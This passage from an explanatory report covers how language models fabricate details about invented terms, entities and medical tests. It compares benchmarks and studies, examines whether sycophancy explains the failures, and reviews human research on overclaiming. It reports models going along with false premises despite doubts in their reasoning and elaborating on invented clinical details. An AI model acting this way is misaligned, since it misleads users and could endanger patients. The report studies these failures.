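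But the task is easier than an ordinary question. A quarter of the names are pairs of English words such as "Blue Apple", which hardly anyone would take for a bacterium. The list of options also reminds the model that it might not know the microbe. A model that picks "NA" from a list could still invent a description of the microbe when a user simply asks about it. Bang and colleagues used open-ended requests for information and noted that Claude 3 models struggled particularly with invented plants and bacteria. The microbe figures are best read as evidence that strong models can recognize such names when something prompts them to check.

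#### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench measures how often language models push back on questions that make no sense. The 100 questions in its second version cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use real technical terms to look legitimate. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition of the nonsense or acceptance of it. According to Arena, a site that ranks AI models, the share of replies graded as clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and setting.

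Most of these questions misuse things that exist, but some use invented names. Steel.dev, which lists benchmark results, includes "plausible nonexistent frameworks" among the 13 techniques used in the questions. One question asks about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution, although no such legal concept exists.

The differences between generations are large. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 pushed back clearly on 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 91%. OpenAI's models rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change in Claude's behavior to the end of 2025. It reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before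 the third quarter of that year.

Arena also states that Claude models fill the top 11 places, with scores down to 74%. That can't be right, because it gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 a score of 78%. Gemma 3 27B scored only 3%, which fits the poor result of the smaller Gemma 3 12B on PHANTOMBENCH.

Longer reasoning did not reliably improve scores, and it lowered them for several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so they put the extra effort into building an answer. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, proposes that the scoring causes part of the effect. The judges are instructed to penalize replies in which the answer outweighs the objection, and reasoning makes most models other than Claude write longer replies.

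The critique compares 25 pairs of settings for the same models. More reasoning raised the score in eight pairs, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in six. The change in length correlated with the change in score at −0.38, so length statistically accounts for only about 14% of the variation in score changes. Arena's explanation, or others, could account for much of the rest.

Ashita Orbis points out that a model can notice the nonsense and still score low because it answers anyway. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a way of scoring it. All three judges gave the reply zero. A keyword search found explicit signs that the model had recognized the nonsense in about 6% of the replies with the lowest grade.

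Giving those replies partial credit would raise the average for Anthropic's models only from 1.35 to 1.36 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average for OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. Bias among the judges does not explain Anthropic's lead, because the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, and the GPT judge scored OpenAI's models higher. The gap between the companies in clear pushback looks real, whether or not clear pushback is the right goal.

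#### AA-Omniscience

The most recent results come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which contains 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The questions all have correct answers and none involve nonexistent entities. The test is still relevant because it separates wrong answers from abstentions, and a model that guesses about an obscure fact may well guess about an invented one too.

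The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions),

which leaves out everything the model got right. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 85.5% for GPT-5.5, 49.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The figure for GPT-5.5 does not mean that 85.5% of its answers were wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, GPT-5.5 was then the most accurate model, with 57% of its answers correct. The hallucination rate means that when GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining.

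The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Later leaders were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and GPT-6 Astra with 44. In Artificial Analysis's newest ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

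The index can rise rapidly because models know more, as well as because they guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. With an index of 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, out of the 32% it did not get right. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, well above the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer model, because the questions it still fails are presumably harder, and models may be more likely to hold false beliefs about harder questions.

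A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer most questions. On a slightly earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small, with about a billion parameters, can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must be declining almost all the rest. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the newest ranking, but it is not in the top three for either accuracy or the index.

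### Whether fabrication has become rarer

Showing that models fabricate less than they used to would require asking older and newer models about the same names and using the same judge with the same instructions. Search would have to be off, because a model that searches for an invented name and finds nothing may decline for that reason alone. The models should also hold similar positions in their companies' ranges, because a difference between an old flagship and a new budget model may reflect their price tier as well as their generation.

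Fabrication rates from different tests cannot be joined into a trend. GPT-4o had a rate of 42% in Bang and colleagues' test in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a year newer, averaged 23% on Jung and Gonen's two smaller sets. This gap could come from the tests rather than the models, because two models that took both tests also had much lower rates in Jung and Gonen's. Mistral 7B v0.3 went from 86% to 34%, and Gemma 2 9B went from 40% to 17%. The difference between the tests is larger than most of the differences between generations that researchers would want to measure.

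Within a single test, a few pairs of models do meet the conditions. All are open models, which do not search the web unless someone connects them to a search tool.

| Earlier model | Later model | Names | Earlier rate (%) | Later rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (2023) | Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 725 legal terms in PHANTOMBENCH | 63.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | HalluLens | 24.0 | 40.8 |
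| Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) | Qwen 3 8B (2025) | All of PHANTOMBENCH | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | Gemma 3 12B (2025) | All of PHANTOMBENCH | 16.5 | 73.3 |

Among the four pairs of open models, the newer version did better in one, about the same in one and much worse in two. Llama's worse result was partly a trade-off for answering more questions about real facts. Llama 3.3 declined 20% of Bang and colleagues' questions of that kind, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 70B, and answered more of them correctly (40% instead of 30%). Meta seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general, which also made it more willing to answer about things that do not exist. Four pairs are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, but they show that a newer version can be considerably worse than the one it replaces.

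For the leading commercial models, BullshitBench comes closest to a consistent comparison across generations. It asks old and new models the same 100 senseless questions and uses the same three judges throughout. Arena does not mention search in describing its method, but search would help less with a senseless question than with an invented name, because the terms in the question are mostly real. Anthropic's models have improved markedly on the benchmark, while OpenAI's and Google's have improved less, and less steadily. It is reasonable to expect some of this improvement to carry over to invented names, since both tests reward a model for challenging the question, but nobody appears to have checked how closely the results correlate.

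AA-Omniscience is less reliable for tracking change over time. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46 between two of Artificial Analysis's rankings with the same model and setting, so the test or its scoring must have changed. Three points is small compared with the distance from zero to 54, but it is half the gap between first and second place on the newest ranking.

Neither HalluLens nor PHANTOMBENCH includes a model released in 2026, and there seems to be no public figure for how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 invents details about nonexistent entities. Companies would naturally publish such a figure in a system card, their report on the tests of a new model. They could use an existing test. Jung and Gonen's two smaller sets contain 2,260 names with four questions each, so comparing a new model with Gemini 2.5 Pro would take about 9,000 short replies.

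## Questions that assume existence and questions that leave it open

Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about each invented name: whether it exists, what it means, when it began or took place, and where. A model's replies can differ greatly depending on the kind of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a meaning for 35% of the 1,060 invented terms in one of the smaller sets. When Jung and Gonen asked it whether the terms were real, it said yes for only 2.8% of them.

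The results give some support to sycophancy as an explanation, meaning that the model could detect that the terms were fake but went along with a user who seemed to believe in them. They don't establish it, because the questions differ in more than the belief they imply.

### Results by type of question

The existence questions include "Is 'X' a real term?" and "Is 'X' a real event?". The others assume that X exists, such as "What does 'X' mean?", "When did 'X' first emerge?" and "Where was 'X' discovered?". The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge did not count as abstentions. On an existence question, a plain "yes" counts against the model.

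| Model | Terms: existence | Meaning | Date | Place | Entities: existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 30.5 | 54.6 | 32.1 | 43.7 | 17.1 | 47.8 | 20.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
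| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5 | 27.6 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 24.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

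All ten models accepted invented terms more often when asked what the terms meant than when asked whether they existed. GPT-OSS 20B had one of the widest gaps, accepting 4.1% of the terms when asked about existence and 54.8% when asked for a meaning. Gemma 3 12B accepted 33.3% even when the question left their existence open, and 87.3% when asked for a meaning.

Most models show the same pattern with entities, but Gemini 2.5 Pro does not. It accepted 29.3% of the invented festivals, elections, accidents and other entities as real when asked whether they existed, and described 28.6% of them when asked what they were. Asking first whether the thing existed would have helped a user very little.

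The gap between the two kinds of question can be wider in larger models. Llama 3 70B accepted fewer invented terms than the 8B version when asked whether they existed (10.9% against 14.3%), but supplied a meaning nearly twice as often (50.9% against 26.4%). From Qwen 3 14B to 32B, the rate of supplying dates for invented entities rose from 10.0% to 33.4%, while the rate of accepting that they existed rose from 3.5% to 8.0%. The poor results of these two larger models therefore come mostly from questions that assume existence.

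Date questions fit the pattern least well. They assume existence as firmly as questions about meaning do, but for invented terms, five of the ten models scored no higher on dates than on existence. In all 17 categories of the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, the clearest case, was more likely to say that an invented thing exists than to give a date for it.

### From the gap to sycophancy

Written out in steps, the argument from these results to sycophancy runs as follows.

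1. When a question leaves existence open, the model rejects the invented entity.
2. When a question assumes existence, the same model supplies details about the same entity.
3. The two questions differ only in what the user seems to believe.
4. So the model supplies the details because it goes along with the user's belief.

The published totals give a minimum for how often a model rejects a term and then describes it anyway. A model that describes 87.3% of the terms but accepts only 33.3% as real must have both rejected and described at least 54% of them. The same subtraction gives minimums of 51% for GPT-OSS 20B and 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the contradiction is common for terms.

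For Gemini 2.5 Pro on entities, the subtraction gives a minimum of zero. The model may still have been inconsistent, because the entities it accepted could differ from the ones it described. But sycophancy can't be the explanation for the entities it accepted when asked outright, because it had made no correct judgment about them for the user's belief to override.

Even a low acceptance rate is ambiguous, because a model might answer "no" whenever someone asks whether a thing is real. Asking about real names would reveal this, but Jung and Gonen's comparison with real names did not include GPT-OSS 20B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the models with the most striking gaps on terms.

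The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the two questions differ only in the belief they imply. If X doesn't exist, "no" is a direct and correct answer to "Is 'X' a real term?", but a model can only answer "What does 'X' mean?" correctly by challenging its assumption, which could be harder whatever the user believes.

The training data may also favor different answers to the two wordings. People who write "Is this a real term?" often have doubts, and the answers to such questions must include many refutations. "What does it mean?" is usually followed by a definition. Questions with false presuppositions may be a small minority. Under the definition used in *CREPE* (2022), a test built from questions people asked online, they make up fewer than 5% of an earlier collection, although heavy filtering of that collection had probably removed some. A model that reproduced these patterns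 would answer the two wordings differently even without any tendency to please.

For the same reason, the existence question is not quite neutral. Asking whether something is real raises the possibility that it isn't. The gap might come as much from a hint of doubt in one question as from a hint of belief in the other. One of the existence templates, "Have you heard of 'X'?", leans the opposite way because it suggests that X exists. Results for each template would help separate these effects.

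Questions also differ in how much of an answer the name itself provides. A model can build a plausible definition from the words in "urodynamic carotid stenosis", one of the invented medical terms, but those words give no clue to when anyone first described it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a meaning for 35% of the invented terms and a date for 2.3%. Both questions assume the term exists, so the user's apparent belief that it does cannot explain the fifteenfold difference.

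Questions about the places and dates of entities also fit this account. The name "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" strongly suggests the festival's location, and all ten models in the table fabricated more often on places than on dates. But some of the invented names also contain a year, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jung and Gonen offer the related explanation that questions about meaning allow a broader range of plausible answers than questions about dates. In support, they found that questions about a term's etymology, uses and relations to other terms also produced more fabrication than questions about dates and places.

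The low rates for dates are also harder to interpret because the judge may count a reply that withholds a date as an abstention, even if the reply treats the term as real. A model asked what a term means has no comparable way to accept the term without describing it. Some models with low rates for dates may therefore have accepted more terms than their scores suggest. This is less of a problem for events, because a real event always has a date. For events, only Llama scored lower on dates than on existence.

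Finally, accepting the user's belief that a festival exists would not give a model the year it began. Sycophancy can explain the invented year only if it includes giving users what they appear to want as well as agreeing with what they appear to believe. The wording of the question changes both, since a user who asks whether the festival exists can be satisfied with "no", while a user who asks when it began appears to believe it exists and wants a year.

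### Questions that would separate the explanations

Jung and Gonen's main contrast changes both the form of the answer and whether the question assumes that its subject exists. Two more questions would separate the effects of these changes.

| Form of answer | Existence left open | Existence assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does X exist? | Did X begin before 1950? |
| Description | What, if anything, is X? | What is X? |

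If the assumption that X exists matters most, fabrication should be frequent for both questions in the right-hand column. If the form of the answer matters most, fabrication should be frequent for both questions in the bottom row, and "What, if anything, is X?" should lead to it almost as often as "What is X?". The yes-or-no question about 1950 would need careful scoring, because a bare "no" could mean that X began later or that there is no X.

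The words "if anything" also hint at doubt. A tester could study that hint separately by having the user express doubt and then ask a question that would normally assume existence: "I suspect my colleague made X up. When was it founded?" A sycophantic model would fabricate less often here than when asked the plain question, but so would a model that sensibly treats the user's doubt as evidence, so the test also needs real names. A model that defers to the user would start to doubt real things when the user does, while one that responds by checking what it has learned would become more cautious about invented names but not about well-known real ones.

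A prompt can also remove the user's belief by attributing the claim to someone else. The user might write, "A leaflet mentions X. I have no idea whether it's right. When was X founded?" If the model still gives a year, it is accepting a claim in the prompt that the user has not endorsed. It could still be complying with the request for a year, so this design separates agreement with a belief from compliance with a request.

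Jung and Gonen print no templates in any of these forms. The closest evidence comes from studies of false claims about real things.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) worded about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge in five ways. The weakest wording was a neutral request for information. The next expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third took the claim for granted, typically mentioning evidence for it. In the two strongest, the user requested an article supporting the claim or demanded one with citations.

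Models agreed with both true and false claims more often as the wording became stronger. Deference to the user would produce this pattern. With reasoning switched on, models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% with the strongest wording. The user's apparent belief alone can't explain the highest figures, because a request to write a supporting article is a different task, which a model might treat as an exercise in persuasion.

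Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning that preceded them. In 57% of these cases, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before endorsing the claim. This seems to be stronger evidence that the models were going along with the user than a difference between two average rates is. However, the sample contains only failures. If models express doubt just as often before correct replies, the doubt does little to explain why these replies went wrong.

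The study also improves on PHANTOMBENCH's comparison of reasoning models, because it tests the same models with reasoning on and off (or at its minimum). Reasoning helped all six models reject false claims. GPT-OSS 20B judged 45% of the false claims correctly with reasoning off and 58% at medium effort. The contrast with invented names may arise because a model can recall relevant facts about a real thing as it reasons, but has none to recall about "entermolecule chemistry".

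Other studies vary who makes a claim or how it is phrased:

- Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, describes a test of 20 models in which they were far more likely to accept medical misinformation written in a physician's voice.
- Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York placed false claims in realistic hospital notes and social media discussions, and nine models could repeat them, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.
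- *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) varies the word or construction that carries the presupposition, the sentence around it and how probable the scenario is.

The physician result suggests that models are influenced by an authoritative source as well as by the user. If the same holds for invented names, some of what looks like sycophancy is a broader tendency to accept what the prompt says. Survey researchers have faced a similar problem, since the wording of a question can also encourage people to claim they know about something invented.

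### Invented details in patient cases

In ordinary use, a question that mentions something nonexistent is often about something else. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, also at the Icahn School of Medicine, tested this in 2025 with 300 short patient cases. Each resembled a clinical note and contained a single invented test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin", a "cardiac spiral sign" and "Casper-Lew Syndrome". One model described the syndrome as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

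The team gave the cases to six models, first without guidance and then with a caution. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* describes the caution as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate. But according to the researchers, quoted by HealthDay, the prompt also told the model to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty.

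Without the caution, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations* gives an average of 66%, which fell to 44% with the caution. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from about 50% to under 25%. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, spoke of cutting the errors "nearly in half", which is accurate for GPT-4o, but the average for all six models fell by a third.

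These cases give a model more reason to assume that something exists than "What does 'X' mean?" does. If a note reports a patient's serum neurostatin, somebody apparently ordered the test and a laboratory ran it. A doctor who had never heard of the test would have some reason to think it exists, but would look it up rather than explain to a colleague what a high value means. The model errs more by interpreting the test than by accepting that it might exist.

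The caution reduced errors when only the instructions changed and the case still contained the same invented detail, which shows that models can avoid many of these errors without new medical knowledge. But this doesn't settle whether the errors were sycophantic. The caution makes the user appear to want a critical interpretation rather than a fluent one, and it also instructs the model to check each detail, so it could help either a sycophantic model or a merely inattentive one.

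In a later test by the same team, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted one fabricated detail into otherwise standard cases. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

The newer model did worse by default but very well once instructed to be careful. On this evidence, GPT-5's high rate was mostly not because it couldn't spot the invented detail. GPT-OSS 20B showed a similar contrast, rejecting nearly all invented terms when asked about them directly but describing more than half of them otherwise. However, the two mitigation prompts may have been worded differently, so GPT-5's larger improvement could be partly due to a better prompt. Before relying on such a prompt, a hospital would need to know how often the prompt makes a model question real but uncommon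 tests.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the patient-case experiment on a model released in 2026. The closest recent study is in orthodontics. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models in May and June 2026, but all five date from 2024 or 2025, and the newest is Claude Opus 4.5. Of the study's 100 questions, 45 contained something invented. Twenty of these were about the invented thing itself, and the other 25 were realistic clinical questions that included it as a detail, such as a nonexistent bracket system named among real ones.

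Five models answered those 45 questions, giving 225 replies. In at least 98 of them (44%), a model described an invented appliance or device at length and without hedging. This figure is rough because Allaf and Ozcan identified such replies with an automatic rule that required at least 500 characters and no phrase from a list of hedges. The rule misses short fabrications and could wrongly count a long reply that rejected the appliance in words not on the list. The study's headline figure is hallucinations in 89.8% of all replies, but most of that comes from citations that Allaf and Ozcan could not verify, including many in answers to questions with nothing invented in them.

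## People who claim to know invented things

People also answer questions about things that do not exist. In *Problems in prejudice* (1946), the American psychologist Eugene Hartley asked college students how close a relationship they would accept with members of various national and ethnic groups, on a scale from marriage into the family to exclusion from the country. He had made up three of the groups, the Danireans, Pireneans and Wallonians. Students who wanted distance from Jews and Black people usually wanted it from the invented groups too, and ratings of the real and invented groups correlated at roughly 0.8.

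No student could have had a bad experience with a Danirean, so the hostility had to come from the student. The other two names are weaker evidence because they resemble the names of real groups. "Wallonians" sounds like the people of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, and "Pireneans" sounds like people from the Pyrenees, so some students may have rated a real group they half recognized.

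Gordon Allport, in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), repeated comments from two of the students. Both wrote that they knew nothing about the groups. One concluded that he would exclude them from the country, and the other that he had no prejudice against them. Each applied his usual way of treating strangers.

### Opinions on invented laws

Survey researchers later asked the public about invented legislation. In the best-known study, from 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. The act did not exist, but about a third of respondents agreed or disagreed. Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions.

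The question did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so the other two-thirds had to volunteer it. Bishop and colleagues also asked some residents a filter question, which is whether they had an opinion at all. With a filter, the share who gave an opinion on the act fell to one in ten or fewer, depending on the wording.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published a similar experiment the same year, but with real bills that almost nobody had heard of. When the question didn't offer "no opinion" as an answer, about 30% of Americans gave an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, and about a quarter gave one on the Monetary Control Bill of 1979. When it did, the shares fell to about 10% and 7%. These figures are close to those for the Public Affairs Act, so whether the law existed seems to have made little difference.

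A filter can also remove real opinions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that offering "no opinion" gives people an easy way to avoid thinking about a question, and that some of those who choose it do have a view. This can happen when a pollster asks about a real law, but not when the act is invented, because the survey is better off without any opinions about it.

### Random answers, face-saving or inference

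Researchers have disagreed about what these answers reflect. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on much of public policy and pick a side more or less at random when an interviewer asks. He based this on interviews with the same Americans over several years, in which answers to some questions changed seemingly by chance from one interview to the next. If he was right, answers about the Public Affairs Act should also be more or less random.

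A second view is that people answer to save face. An interviewer who asks about an act implies that an informed citizen would know of it, and admitting ignorance is slightly embarrassing. On this view, filters reduce pseudo-opinions because they make "no opinion" a respectable answer.

Schuman and Presser favored a third explanation, that people make an educated guess about what an obscure law does and then give a sensible opinion of the law they have imagined. A person who worries about inflation might well support something called the Monetary Control Bill. Guessing is reasonable, since pollsters seldom ask about laws that do not exist.

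The coin-flip account is the easiest to test, because random answers should be unrelated to anything else about the person. Hartley's correlation counts against it. So does an experiment by *The Washington Post*, which asked about the Public Affairs Act again in 1995. The newspaper told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. Opinions divided along party lines, so people were using whatever information the question contained.

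In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) also found that a significant minority of the British public would give opinions on policy issues that did not exist. They argue that people infer what the question probably means, then answer based on party loyalties and current political arguments.

Their other results also give some support to the face-saving explanation. Earlier American studies had found pseudo-opinions mostly among less educated people. In Britain, pseudo-opinions were more common among people who said they were interested in politics, especially when the question about interest came first. Someone who has just told an interviewer that they follow politics closely has a reason to seem informed. People with more political knowledge were less likely to give pseudo-opinions, but knowledge had a weaker effect than interest.

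Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green of Nuffield College, Oxford, found something similar when they asked people in Britain whether they had heard of several new political parties, including the real Brexit Party and some invented ones. According to UnHerd's summary of the result (2021), paying close attention to politics does not guarantee accuracy.

A person may answer a question about an invented thing in order to look informed, and may still infer the answer from the thing's name. Such inference justifies an opinion much better than a claim of recognition. Supporting a bill because its name suggests lower inflation is defensible even if the bill turns out not to exist, but the name gives no grounds for saying that one has heard of the bill, which is a claim about one's own past.

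### Scoring claims to recognize things

Psychologists call it overclaiming when a person claims to know something that does not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) traces the term to a 1972 study in which Phillips and Clancy asked people about invented consumer items. A list of only invented items can't distinguish a person who recognizes everything from one who knows a great deal and is a little careless. Paulhus and colleagues therefore mixed invented items, called foils, with real ones.

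Their Over-Claiming Questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as fine arts, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and three invented ones. The physical science items, for example, include the real terms "plate tectonics" and "photon" and the invented terms "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid". People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well).

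The scoring uses signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish two kinds of things separately from how readily they say yes. It starts from the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of real items a person claims to know, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of foils they claim to know.

The theory assumes that every item produces some feeling of familiarity, and that real items feel more familiar on average than foils, with a spread around each average that follows the same bell curve. A person claims an item when the feeling exceeds their threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

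*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. A person who claims to know foils as often as real items has a *d′* of zero, however many items they claim.

Response bias is the position of the threshold. A common measure is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

which is positive for people who are reluctant to say yes and negative for people who say it readily. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high score means more claiming.) Three imaginary people show how the measures work.

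| Person | Real items claimed (of 120) | Foils claimed (of 30) | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Ben | 108 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Carl | 108 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.44 | −1.06 |

Ben claims three times as many foils as Ana, but he is just as good at telling real items from invented ones. He needs less familiarity before he says yes. If a warning made him as strict as Ana, he would stop claiming six foils, but also 24 real items he had recognized. Carl claims as many real items as Ben, but this is weak evidence of his knowledge because he also claims most of the foils.

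In the first of four studies, 137 Canadian students had a hit rate of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, counting any rating above 0 as a claim. A student with exactly these rates would have a *d′* of about 0.52 and a *c* of about 0.41. Some of the false alarms may reflect only faint familiarity with a name, since even a rating of 1 counted as a claim. Paulhus and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the six possible cutoffs on the scale and averaged the results.

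Sensitivity predicted scores on a short IQ test. Bias predicted narcissism and self-deceptive enhancement, a scale that measures the flattering beliefs people sincerely hold about themselves. Bias did not predict impression management, the deliberate effort to look good to others. This suggests that the students who overclaimed mostly believed what they wrote.

Two of the other studies changed the instructions. When Paulhus and colleagues warned students that some items did not exist, overclaiming fell, but narcissistic students still overclaimed more than other students. Narcissistic students were also more likely to report having seen the warning, apparently whether or not they had received it. In a separate group, students overclaimed more when asked to make a good impression than when answering honestly, even though they knew some items were invented. So people have some control over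 their threshold for claiming to know something, and sincere belief in their own knowledge can't fully explain overclaiming.

The foils are another complication. Someone who has never heard of chlorine has no reason to recognize "cholarine", while someone who has may take it for a misprint. Paulhus and colleagues acknowledged that such items may attract people with partial knowledge. They also kept the foils that separated narcissists from other people, so the link with narcissism is somewhat less surprising.

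*Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) posed the most serious challenge, using a large sample from the general community. Bias scores were unrelated to self-deceptive enhancement or to the gap between people's opinion of themselves and an outside standard. Only one version of the score was related to narcissism, and only modestly. The scores were consistently, and sometimes strongly, related to careless responding.

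A bored person who picks ratings at random can look like an overclaimer. Six of the seven possible ratings are above 0, so they appear to claim knowledge of about 86% of the foils. Their *c*, averaged over the six cutoffs, is zero, which still indicates more overclaiming than the typical student's. Their *d′* is also zero, which would reveal the problem, but a researcher who looks only at bias would count them as boastful. Carelessness can't be the full explanation either, because removing its effect statistically did little to restore the expected relationships.

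### Feeling like an expert

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested whether people claim to know invented things in the subjects they think they know best. In one experiment, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about these three, regardless of how much they actually knew.

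The pattern was specific to the subject. People who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology, so a general habit of boasting or ticking high numbers would not explain it. Warning people that some terms were invented reduced overclaiming overall, as Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* reports, but the link between self-perceived knowledge and overclaiming remained just as strong. Atir and colleagues concluded that the link does not come from trying to impress anyone.

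To find out whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, Atir and colleagues randomly assigned people to take an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. The easy quiz made people rate their knowledge of geography more highly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they were then more likely than the other two groups to claim to know invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon. Some of them may have known the name from the real Cashmere in neighboring Washington, but that can't explain the difference between the groups, because the quizzes were assigned at random.

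Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, describes the likely mechanism as a "feeling of knowing". People who don't clearly remember a term rely on a general sense of having seen it before. "Meta-toxin" resembles real words in biology, and someone who believes they know biology is inclined to take that resemblance as a sign that they know the term.

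The title of Fradera's article overstates the evidence, because thinking oneself an expert is different from being one. Atir and colleagues later pooled 17 of their own studies and found that people who actually know more about a subject overclaim less. This effect is modest, according to OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. Sturgis and Smith found the same pattern, with political interest in place of perceived expertise.

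In seven further studies, people claimed more knowledge of invented terms when the real terms listed with them were familiar. They claimed to know more about an invented "reversed index" when it appeared beside "bond" and "debt" than beside "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility", according to OBHDP (2025). Recognizing the easy terms apparently led people to conclude that they knew about finance and so probably knew the invented terms too. Overclaiming rates from two questionnaires are therefore hard to compare unless the real items are equally difficult.

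This also makes the British evidence for face-saving less clear. Saying they are interested in politics could make people feel that they must have heard of the issue, as the easy quiz did, so Sturgis and Smith's order effect fits either explanation.

### Invented mathematics in a school survey

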